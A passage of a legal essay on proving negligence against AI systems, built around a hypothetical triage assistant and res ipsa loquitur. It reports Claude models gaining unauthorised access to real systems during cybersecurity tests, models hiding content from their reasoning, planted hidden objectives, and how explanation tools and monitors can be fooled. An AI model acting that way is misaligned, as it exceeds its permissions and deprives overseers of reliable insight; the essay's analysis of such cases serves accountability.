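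LexVisio gave the date of the mini-conference as 15 October 2026. The next day IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could challenge American courts. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, had asked the committee in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether either rule was necessary. The sceptics seem to have gained influence. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a project stalled by worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it.

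Without Rule 707, a patient who wants to keep the vendor's auditing tool out of evidence has to argue either that its rating amounts to an expert opinion, so Rule 702 should apply by analogy, or that the rating would mislead the jury more than help it. Her lawyer should make these arguments before trial, because a juror who has heard "99.9 per cent safe" is unlikely to forget it.

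## Whether interpretability and a model's own reasoning can serve as forensic evidence

A system log records the patient's words on the evening of her call, the model version, and the advice to wait until morning. Experts can use interpretability methods to study the model's internal computations and try to explain why it gave that advice. Many models also write intermediate text before they answer, and this visible reasoning can look like the explanation a jury wants.

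### When a negligence claim needs the reason

The patient can prove most of her allegations from records and re-runs, without knowing why the model gave bad advice. The reason matters more when the possible causes are inside the model and nobody can test them separately. Suppose she had also told the assistant she had been anxious all week, and re-runs show that callers who mention anxiety get wrong advice far more often than others. The developer may have pretrained the model on text that describes breathlessness as a sign of panic, or the vendor may have taught it this habit through its fine-tuning examples. The two companies will blame each other, and swapping components cannot settle the argument if nobody can still run the model as it was before fine-tuning.

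The reason can also bear on breach, because a developer may argue that nobody could have known about the flaw. If careful developers were already running an internal test that would have exposed it, this developer should have known too. The test only has to have been good enough, on the date of release, to warn of a problem, even if it can't explain the patient's call.

### Which words drove the answer

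LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools for explaining a single decision without looking inside the model. Both make many altered copies of an input, run the model on each, and fit a simple formula that predicts the model's output near the original. The fitted formula g minimises the sum of π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² over the altered copies x′, plus a penalty for complexity. Here f(x′) is the model's output, g(x′) is the formula's prediction, and π(x′) is the weight given to each copy. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP differs mainly in taking its weights from a game theory method for dividing credit among players.

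In the triage case, such a tool might show that "chest pain" pushed the answer towards hospital and that "anxious" pushed it more strongly towards waiting. An expert could offer this as evidence of which words most influenced the advice.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model's owner can hide its bias from both tools. The altered copies of a case that the tools feed to the model often look unlike real data, so the owner can train a second program to recognise them. The system then applies a biased rule to real cases and a harmless one to altered copies, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. The researchers tested this with classifiers that decided purely on race, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants and 1,994 communities, or purely on gender, using data on 1,000 loan applicants. They report that standard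 versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important. A later paper, *SHLIME* (2025), aimed to counter such attacks.

Few vendors would go to that trouble, but a model that recognises a test could produce a similar result without anyone intending it. An expert can reduce the risk by using real calls. She could compare logged callers who mentioned anxiety with those who reported the same symptoms but didn't mention it. She could also replay a patient's message 1,000 times with the word "anxious" and 1,000 times without it, and count the wrong answers. If removing the word cuts them from 600 to 30, it affected the model's answers. This test is simpler than fitting a formula and easier to defend in court, and the vendor's expert can repeat it in an afternoon.

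### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a message, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read one fact from them. For the triage assistant, an expert would collect the activations from several thousand calls that doctors had labeled as emergencies or non-emergencies, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe classifies the patient's call as an emergency with high confidence, the model's internal state contained that information even though its reply told her to wait.

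A probe shows that the information was present but not that the model used it. This is a serious gap in proving what caused the advice, but it may not matter for breach, because a probe can serve as a safeguard. Suppose one flags 90 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers and 2 per cent of its right ones. Over a year it would flag 720 of the 800 wrong answers and about 4,000 right ones, so nurses would have to review about 13 calls a day. An expert can measure those rates on marked calls just as she would for a filter, and the jury doesn't need to learn how the probe works. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that simple probes could tell when a model they had deliberately corrupted was about to misbehave, though a planted fault may be easier to detect than an accidental one. The vendor usually can't see the activations, so an allegation of failing to use a probe suits a claim against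 the developer.

Researchers use **sparse autoencoders** to try to identify which concepts are active in a model at a given moment. This is hard to do from the activations directly, because a single number in them often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder approximates the activations x as a sum of features, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the list of features d is much longer than x and nearly all the multipliers z are zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that trigger it. In the triage case, an expert might testify that the features for anxiety and reassurance were active when the model wrote its reply and that no feature for blood clots was.

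Tests against known answers suggest that such testimony would be unsafe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many of them four leading sparse autoencoder designs could find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best found 43 per cent. They mostly found the most common features. Pulmonary embolism is a rare topic in most text, so if an expert reports that no feature for it was active, the tool may simply have missed the feature.

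The same team then trained autoencoders on two small open models and froze some of the components at random values. The partly random versions scored about as well as the fully trained ones on how interpretable their features looked (0.87 against 0.90) and on making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A vendor's lawyer could ask the patient's expert whether a partly random autoencoder would have produced an equally convincing list of concepts.

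Even a correctly identified feature may have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes small experiments on features whose correct form was known. Some features matched that form almost perfectly but had no causal effect. The share was 9 per cent in an excellent autoencoder and up to 77 per cent in a degraded one.

### Changing the computation

Researchers can test whether an internal feature matters by **intervening** on it, that is, altering the activations while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. One common technique adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers found by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. An expert in the triage case could suppress the direction associated with anxiety and replay the call. If wrong advice fell from 60 per cent of replies to 10 per cent, and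 suppressing random directions of the same size left it at 60, the anxiety direction would be a but-for cause of most of those wrong replies.

This experiment is the closest interpretability comes to the legal test for causation. The control with random directions is essential because any large disturbance can change an answer. But the experiment would show only that an association with anxiety produced the advice, not whether the developer or the vendor introduced that association.

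**Circuit tracing** tries to map the whole route from input to output, showing which features activated which others. A traced circuit for the patient's call might run from "breathless" and "anxious" to a feature for panic attacks, then to one for reassurance, then to "wait until morning". Jurors are most likely to ask how the assistant got from her words to its advice, and the circuit would show them.

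Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, warns that researchers routinely apply findings from circuits traced in toy models to frontier systems. But in 2025 Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and estimated that its methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. At that rate, an expert who traced forty similar calls would get about ten clear diagrams and would have to tell the court about the other thirty, since the calls that trace cleanly may not resemble the patient's.

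### Tracing an answer to the training data

Šekrst's own study shows how to trace a model's habit back to the decision that created it, using the stock denial that chatbots give when someone asks whether they are conscious. Šekrst studied two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose makers had published the training text and copies of the models saved at intermediate stages. The study generated about 90,000 pieces of text from 66 stages of pretraining and OLMo 2's three released stages of later training. Šekrst also counted the relevant phrases in four bodies of training text and found that the denial was almost absent from the vast pretraining text but common in the small set of example dialogues that the developer used afterwards.

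The size and origin of that second set matter for a negligence claim. OLMo 2's first stage of fine-tuning used about 0.6 billion word-pieces, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. Nobody can explain why a given sentence appears in trillions of words collected from the internet, but as Šekrst points out, someone decided to include each sentence in a set of example dialogues. A plaintiff can call that decision careless.

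Suppose discovery in the triage case produces the vendor's 5,000 fine-tuning dialogues. A search, which needs no interpretability, finds 300 in which the caller mentions both breathlessness and anxiety, and the reply reassures the caller in every one. The patient's lawyer can ask who wrote the dialogues and whether a doctor checked them. An expert could then repeat the fine-tuning without those 300. If the wrong answers disappeared, that would link the dialogues to the advice.

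The method requires the training data, which outsiders don't have for closed frontier models. A court is more likely to order a developer to produce a few thousand dialogues than a pretraining collection. Šekrst's models were also small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the same habits might arise differently in a large commercial system.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Laboratories can test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective: to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in training would reward, including exploiting their errors. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send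 the model messages, did not.

The result is encouraging because it suggests that an expert with access to the model and its data can find things that an expert who can only chat with the model can't. But it is weak evidence of forensic reliability. The study involved one model and four teams, and because the model did have a planted objective, the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would report one in a model that had none.

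Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

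| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many text fragments for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a steering vector meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the models' activations helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but lowered it by between 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. Two tools that needed no access to the activations raised this to 15 of 16.

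A court would be stricter than this benchmark, because an expert can't offer the jury ten explanations and claim success if one is right. If the ten guesses were equally plausible, an agent using the best tool would be right about 6 per cent of the time if it had to choose one. Real investigators could probably do better by ranking their guesses. They would also start from a known bad output, which the agent did not have.

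Honesty steering gave the worst result, though lawyers might find it the most tempting technique. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. A jury should not hear a "confession" that an expert obtained by altering a model's activations.

### Visible reasoning as a record

Suppose the vendor's log contains the text the model wrote before it answered the patient: "Chest pain and breathlessness could mean a clot. Caller reports anxiety. Guidance says to limit referrals. Advise rest." The text reads like a nurse's notes, and the patient's lawyer would show it in court.

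The passage can prove two things. One is that the vendor's own system had recorded the danger before the advice went out. To show this, she doesn't need to prove that the text describes the model's real computation. The vendor could have run a program that searched the reasoning for possible emergencies, and it would have caught this one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports this use. It reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought (its visible reasoning) for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

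If she offers the passage to show that the guidance on referrals caused the advice, she is relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. A 2025 study by Anthropic researchers tested how complete such accounts are by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, such as a note in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

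*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models' disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Among the types of hint, those that appealed to consistency were disclosed least often, at 35.5 per cent. Three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so an expert who testifies that a model "discloses its reasons 80 per cent of the time" should expect questions about how disclosure was graded.

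Young also found that the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5 per cent of cases, judged by keywords, but in their final answers in only about 28.6 per cent. A log that keeps only the answers will miss most of these acknowledgements.

These rates show how much weight to give an omission from the model's reasoning. Suppose the patient's other evidence puts the chance at 50 per cent that the vendor's instruction to avoid needless referrals produced the advice, and the reasoning never mentions the instruction. If the model's reasoning mentions such influences 25 per cent of the time, and never cites an instruction that had no effect, the omission lowers the chance only to about 43 per cent. If it mentions them 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. A vendor that relies on the omission therefore needs the disclosure rate for its own model, measured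 on calls like the patient's. A rate measured on multiple-choice exam questions is a poor substitute. Deleting the instruction and replaying the call would provide better evidence than either rate.

Asking the model afterwards produces even weaker evidence. Šekrst argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if the statement really refers to that model and depends on the state it reports. None of the systems in the study met both conditions. If a lawyer asks the assistant why it told the patient to wait, it has no memory of the call, and giving it a transcript would only let it compose a plausible explanation. *HANSARD* (2026), which proposes a design for preserving evidence about AI agents, calls self-reports "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony".

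### Models that write less down

Visible reasoning may become a poorer record of how a model reached its output as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argued that a model that can't easily shape its reasoning can't easily hide things in it. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, had found that better pretraining and some changes of architecture improve a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make the reasoning easier for the model to control. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

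Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar trends on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take a student up to about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate based on a wider set of tasks, gives a figure of probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range from 8 minutes to an hour.

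A nurse needs far less than 40 minutes to decide whether someone with chest pain should go to hospital. A model like Astra could therefore reach its triage advice without written reasoning, and any text it did write might have played no part in the decision. The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation of Astra as describing "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence" that a monitor needs.

The AISI study also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It tested only explicit instructions and gives no figure for ordinary use. In a lawsuit, such an instruction would normally be in the system prompt, which is another reason to preserve the prompt with the reasoning.

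Companies that deploy a model often never receive the full text of its reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what the main suppliers let customers see in May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning, and some of Anthropic's most advanced models omitted it by default. The triage vendor's log might therefore contain only another model's summary of the reasoning. If the raw text survives, it is on the developer's servers, so the patient's preservation letter to the developer should cover it.

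### Anthropic's inquiry into its own models

The most detailed public example of a developer investigating its models' conduct concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models able to reach the internet.

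Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three incidents and treated them mainly as operational failures. It attributed the models' attacks on real targets to a belief that the targets were part of the simulation. The evidence for that belief was mostly the models' visible reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew the claim, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

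The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which the company found while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records from training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other cases as serious.

For the three incidents it studied in depth, Anthropic used four methods:

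- reading the models' reasoning alongside their actions;
- stopping a transcript partway, asking the model a question and recording its answer;
- applying interpretability tools to the activations;
- editing the evidence in a transcript and re-running the model from that point.

The methods gave different results for Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried Anthropic most. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79 per cent of them likely to come from real systems. Asked whether its actions might cause real harm, the model answered yes 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent when told that its answer was private. Stronger signs that the target was real changed the model's writing but had little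 effect on its actions, and it mostly stood down only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and "recklessness", pursuing a task even when it could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to conceal evidence. The interpretability results provided only weak support. One of the tools produces plain-English explanations of activations, and the company warns that these can contain made-up details. Anthropic also examined its training process and found no single root cause.

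Anthropic's tests indicate that a monitor reading the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because references to a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The same text had misled the company's staff in July. A jury reading such a transcript without an expert could easily make the same mistake, which could favour either side.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. But the public can't read the 481 million transcripts, examine the model's activations or look for a root cause in the training data. AI graders classified many of the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't check all of their decisions by hand. In a lawsuit, the injured party's expert would need the graders' instructions and a sample of those decisions.

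Two statements in the assessment would help such a plaintiff more than any of its findings about the models' internal states, and neither depends on what a model believed. Anthropic says it had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier documentation, which bears on what it could foresee. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, which is close to an admission of but-for causation.

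### How a judge might rate the methods

The table applies four of the *Daubert* factors to each method.

| Method | Can the other side test it? | Error rate | Standards | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | Yes, with access to the model | Varies with settings, and an owner can fool them | Public software | Wide use on simple classifiers |
| Probes | Yes, on marked examples | Measurable for each probe | None for court use | Good for showing that information is present |
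| Sparse autoencoders | Partly, since real models have no answer key | 57 to 93 per cent of known features missed in one test | None | Disputed |
| Intervening on activations | Yes, with random controls | Unknown for any single answer | None | Good for causes inside a model |
| Circuit tracing | Rarely, without the developer's tools | No clear result on most prompts | None | Early research |
| Searching training data | Yes, from the same files | Small for the search, unknown for its link to the output | Ordinary text search | Strong for what the data contains |
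| Visible reasoning | Yes, if the raw text survives | Omitted 10 to 75 per cent of hints that changed the answer, depending on the model | Proposals only | Good for monitoring, poor as a full explanation |

Standards are most developed for visible reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into five successive conditions and proposes an indicator for each, so the first to fail shows where monitoring broke down. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file their reports on monitorability with the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Such a filing could show that a developer knew its model's reasoning was incomplete when it sold the model.

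Interpretability would be most useful in court if experts used it to make predictions. Suppose the patient's expert finds that the anxiety direction drives the bad advice. Before testing further, she predicts in writing that callers who mention panic attacks or a stressful job will also get worse advice, and she lists some phrases that no one had thought to try. Doctors then grade the replies to 3,000 new messages. If the prediction holds, jurors can rely on the doctors' grades without having to trust the method that led to the prediction.

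Blind tests could also establish error rates for experts, as they do for fingerprint examiners. An examiner would receive twenty models, half of them with planted flaws, and the organisers would publish how often she missed a flaw or reported one that wasn't there. AuditBench's models are public, so much of the material for such a test already exists. Developers may also find these methods hard to attack, because a company that relied on probes to decide that its model was safe to release can't easily tell a jury that probes are worthless.

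One objection to this evidence is that most of its value comes from the confirming test. An expert who began with a list of phrases that worried patients commonly use could find the same 3,000 messages without examining the model's activations. With a closed model, only the developer can run the internal methods or let someone else run them, and it can choose which tool and prompts to use and which results to disclose. The tools often need rebuilding for each new model version. Jurors may also give a diagram of an AI's "thoughts" far more weight than its error rate justifies, and federal judges can exclude evidence on that ground.

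Better methods also cannot recover reasoning that a model never wrote down or that a company discarded. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny. This suggests that the patient could allege, without explaining why the model answered as it did, that the vendor was careless to put a model with unreadable reasoning on a medical telephone line when a comparable model would have left text for a monitor to check. The claim would be weak if the unreadable model gave far fewer wrong answers, even with a monitor catching some of the comparable model's errors.

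## When the failure itself counts as evidence of carelessness

A plaintiff with no log, test report or expert can still point to the accident itself as evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper floor of a Liverpool shop and hit a man. He could not show how it had come loose, but the English court let him recover damages because barrels don't usually fall out of buildings when people handle them carefully. Lawyers call this reasoning res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The triage patient would like to argue similarly that a careful company's assistant does not tell a woman with chest pain and breathlessness to wait until morning.

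### The American and English tests

American courts often take their wording from the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 328D of the second Restatement of Torts (1965), the accident must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, and the evidence must sufficiently eliminate other causes, including the plaintiff's own conduct. Plaintiffs usually eliminate other causes by showing that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever did the harm. Ramakrishnan describes this version as a test of control.

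Courts have not always applied the control requirement literally. In the 1944 Coca-Cola case, the majority relied on res ipsa loquitur even though the bottle had left the company's possession, because the injured waitress offered evidence that nobody had mishandled it since.

Section 17 of the third Restatement (2010) drops the reference to control. A jury may infer negligence if the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because a class of actors was negligent, and the defendant is the relevant member of that class. This wording also corrects a logical error in the older one, because a mistake can be rare among careful vendors and still come mostly from them if nearly all vendors are careful.

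The English test dates from an 1865 case about bags of sugar that fell on a customs officer at a London dock. It requires that the thing that did the harm was under the defendant's management, that proper care normally prevents such accidents, and that the defendant has failed to explain what happened. In *George v Eagle Air Services* (2009), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, applied the test to a plane crash in St Lucia because aircraft do not usually crash without fault and the airline had offered no explanation.

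### Inference or reversed burden

Courts disagree about how much the plaintiff gains. In most American states, she gains a permitted inference. Her case reaches the jury, which may find the defendant careless without further proof but doesn't have to, even if the defendant offers no evidence. In California, the jury must find negligence if the defendant offers no evidence of its care. If the defendant does offer some, the jury weighs all the evidence as usual.

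A stronger rule would reverse the burden of persuasion, so that the defendant loses unless it proves it took care. Colorado had this rule until 2014, when its Supreme Court decided that only the burden of production should move to the defendant. English judges keep the burden on the claimant throughout, as the Privy Council confirmed in *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), where a coach had crossed the central reservation of a Hong Kong road.

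Even the weakest version would keep a court from ruling that the triage patient has no evidence of breach for a jury to consider, which is the first risk she faces.

### Three difficulties with AI

Several companies share control of the assistant. The developer holds the weights, the vendor wrote the system prompt, and the clinic chose the settings. The caller also has some control, by supplying the words. In 1948, a California appeals court refused to apply res ipsa loquitur against a San Francisco hotel after an armchair fell from one of its windows onto a pedestrian during celebrations of Japan's surrender. The court reasoned that guests had at least partial control of the furniture.

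*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is more helpful to her. A man had his appendix removed and woke with an injured shoulder. The California Supreme Court required all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct, since he had been unconscious and could not know which of them was at fault. She knows as little about what happened inside the assistant. But the *Ybarra* defendants had treated one man in one hospital, and each could be expected to know something about what happened. A developer may not know what its customer's prompt contained, and courts have been slow to extend *Ybarra* to defendants who are strangers to one another. Her best target is the vendor, which selected the components and sold them as a product.

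Ramakrishnan goes further in objecting to the control test, arguing that a developer controls its model whether it was careful or reckless, so control does little to show which it was.

The second difficulty is that a language model sometimes fails however much care its makers take. A barrel in a well-run warehouse almost never falls, but an assistant with the best filter on the market still gives wrong advice on some calls, and no one can tell from a single wrong answer whether a careful vendor would have prevented it.

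Jurors also know from ordinary life how barrels behave, but not how often a careful company's triage assistant makes a mistake. Early aviation raised the same problem. Some American courts at first refused to infer negligence from a crash, then began to allow the inference as air travel became routine. An expert can supply the missing knowledge in the meantime, but a plaintiff who has to hire one loses part of the advantage of relying on the inference.

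### Working the inference in numbers

Suppose careless vendors' assistants give 4 wrong answers per 1,000 urgent messages, as the triage vendor's did, and careful vendors' assistants give 0.5, the rate Filter A would have achieved. If five careless and five careful vendors each handle 200,000 urgent messages a year, the careless vendors' assistants give 4,000 wrong answers and the careful vendors' give 500. Of the 4,500 people who receive wrong answers, 89 per cent received them from a careless vendor.

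If only one of the ten vendors is careless, it produces 800 wrong answers and the nine careful vendors together produce 900. Only 47 per cent of the victims then got their answer from the careless vendor, so a plaintiff who relied on the error alone should lose.

If a share p of vendors is careless, the chance that an error came from one of them is 4p ÷ (4p + 0.5(1 − p)). This chance is above 50 per cent when p is more than one in nine. The table shows how it changes with the careful vendors' error rate, keeping careless vendors at 4 per 1,000.

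| Share of vendors who are careless | Careful vendors err 2 per 1,000 | Careful vendors err 0.5 per 1,000 | Careful vendors err 0.05 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| One in four | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| One in ten | 18% | 47% | 90% |

A failure is therefore strong evidence of carelessness when care nearly eliminates such failures, and weak evidence when care only halves them. In the right-hand column, the proportion of careless vendors hardly affects the result.

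The patient's argument depends on how much more often careless vendors make this mistake than careful ones do. The vendor's lawyer will correctly point out that even a perfectly careful vendor would have given 100 people bad advice that year, but that would only defeat an argument that careful vendors never make the mistake.

Causation is a subtler problem. Res ipsa loquitur is supposed to support a finding that negligence caused the accident, but a careless vendor would have made 100 of its 800 mistakes even with the filter. If five vendors in ten are careless, 3,500 of the 4,500 errors were preventable, or 78 per cent. If only one in ten is careless, the share is 41 per cent. The break-even point rises from one careless vendor in nine to one in seven. Medical uncertainty lowers these shares further. If prompt treatment had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the injury, the 78 per cent falls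 to 62.

The inference depends on the share of triage calls that careless vendors handle, so a few large careless vendors would strengthen it. Nobody knows that share. An expert could test rival products to estimate how often a careful vendor's product errs, but the share handled by careless vendors depends on what counts as careless, which is close to the question the jury has to answer. Jurors who can't tell whether that share is one in two or one in ten should find for the vendor under the ordinary burden of proof and for the patient under a reversed one. It makes some sense for the vendor to bear that uncertainty, since it knows its own error rate and can easily disclose a good one.

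If discovery produces the 4-in-1,000 report, the patient no longer needs to infer the vendor's error rate. The doctrine is most useful to plaintiffs who sue before getting the records or who never get them.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a version of res ipsa loquitur for AI. A plaintiff who shows that a model malfunctioned would satisfy the burden of production on breach, so she would reach the jury and could win without expert testimony or any other evidence of what the developer did wrong. He thinks courts could start with the intuitive idea of a malfunction and later choose one or both of two definitions:

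- the model acted much as a human agent might, in a way that would be a serious and harmful legal wrong, such as a crime or an intentional tort, if a human had done it;
- the model violated a clear or concrete safety expectation of its user or of third parties.

He borrows the idea from product liability, where many states accept a clear malfunction as circumstantial evidence of a defect. He argues that a flagrant failure is usually a good proxy for negligence, because the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. He is assuming that flagrant failures belong in the right-hand column of the table.

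Ramakrishnan's main example is a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself. A person who did that could be guilty of a crime in California and in England, so the first definition easily applies. Under the rule, the parents in *Raine*, who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide, could reach a jury on breach without proving that OpenAI cut its safety testing short. OpenAI could still present evidence that it took care. It also says that Adam Raine got around its safeguards, and jurors who believed that might conclude that the model had not malfunctioned. The rule would not help the family prove causation, which Ramakrishnan assumes the plaintiff can establish separately.

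He would treat a chatbot that confirms a psychotic user's delusions the same way. That case depends more on the second definition, since agreeing with a deluded person is not usually a crime.

The triage error fits less well. A nurse who told the patient to wait would at worst have been negligent, so the first definition doesn't apply. Under the second, the patient can argue that anyone who reports chest pain and breathlessness expects to be told to go to hospital. That argument would be strong if the vendor had advertised that its assistant never misses an emergency, and weaker if the clinic's recorded greeting warned callers that the assistant makes mistakes. But callers know that human nurses also misjudge symptoms, and courts generally refuse to infer negligence from a wrong diagnosis alone. If the rule covered every wrong answer, the patient would have an easier claim against the vendor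 than against a nurse who gave the same advice.

A careful triage vendor gives wrong advice 100 times a year, whereas a careful chatbot company should very rarely see its model encourage a suicide. Nobody has published the rates needed to confirm this, however. A developer with hundreds of millions of users might also have a few such cases after taking every known precaution, and a rule that treats the failure itself as evidence of carelessness would send each case to a jury.

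### Objections and replies

Ramakrishnan accepts one objection's premise, that the rule moves negligence towards strict liability. A permitted inference may be as bad in practice as automatic liability for a corporate defendant facing a grieving family and a transcript. But the developer can still win by persuading the jury that it took reasonable care, so it still has a legal reason to be careful.

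Ramakrishnan takes more seriously the worry that the rule would reduce what the public learns. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness search a company's internal emails, and what they find can damage its reputation and prompt regulators to act. A plaintiff who can win with a transcript has less reason to search. He cites research suggesting that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the damages do, and evidence that private lawsuits have helped to bring about car recalls.

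He first replies, on moral grounds, that someone who very probably has a good claim should not have to bear extra cost and risk so that the public can learn about the company. He also replies that plaintiffs will investigate the company's conduct anyway, because punitive damages, and in practice awards for pain and suffering, depend on how badly it behaved. The early suits against OpenAI give this second reply some support, since the complaints are full of allegations about rushed testing and overruled staff. But those plaintiffs drafted their complaints under the present law, which gives them every reason to make such allegations, so the complaints can't show what plaintiffs would do if they no longer needed to make them.

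The strength of this objection depends on the form of the rule. Under a permitted inference, a vendor can stay silent and hope the jury doesn't draw it. If the burden of production or persuasion shifts, the vendor has to bring its own test records to court, and the plaintiff can cross-examine its witnesses about them. That could reveal more than the present system does when the plaintiff can't afford a long fight over discovery.

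### Strict liability for frontier systems

For the most advanced systems, Weil would drop the question of breach and apply the strict liability that courts use for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. This would help an injured person, who would not need the release approval, the test report or an expert on good practice. Weil also argues that a developer that must pay for every injury has a reason to look for precautions nobody has yet invented, and to hold a model back when none exist.

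Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could adopt this under existing doctrine. The third Restatement excludes any activity in common usage, and he expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers soon. Courts also tend to look for danger in the activity itself, and have held that selling guns does not qualify because the danger lies in their misuse. Deciding which capabilities count would also be hard. A model that can attack a power grid on its own probably would, but he asks whether a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, would too.

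He also objects in principle that strict liability ignores benefits the developer doesn't collect. A freely available model with strong hacking skills might help some criminals but help many more people defend their systems. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the crimes without crediting it for the better defences, while a jury applying negligence can weigh both. Supporters of strict liability can answer that blasting is useful too, yet is subject to strict liability, and that a legislature can subsidise a beneficial activity without making its victims pay for it.

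Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability gives poor incentives when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and has three safety regimes to choose from. The last two columns below follow from his figures, assuming the developer can lose no more than its assets.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected total cost if liable | Total cost if not liable |
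|---|---|---|---|---|
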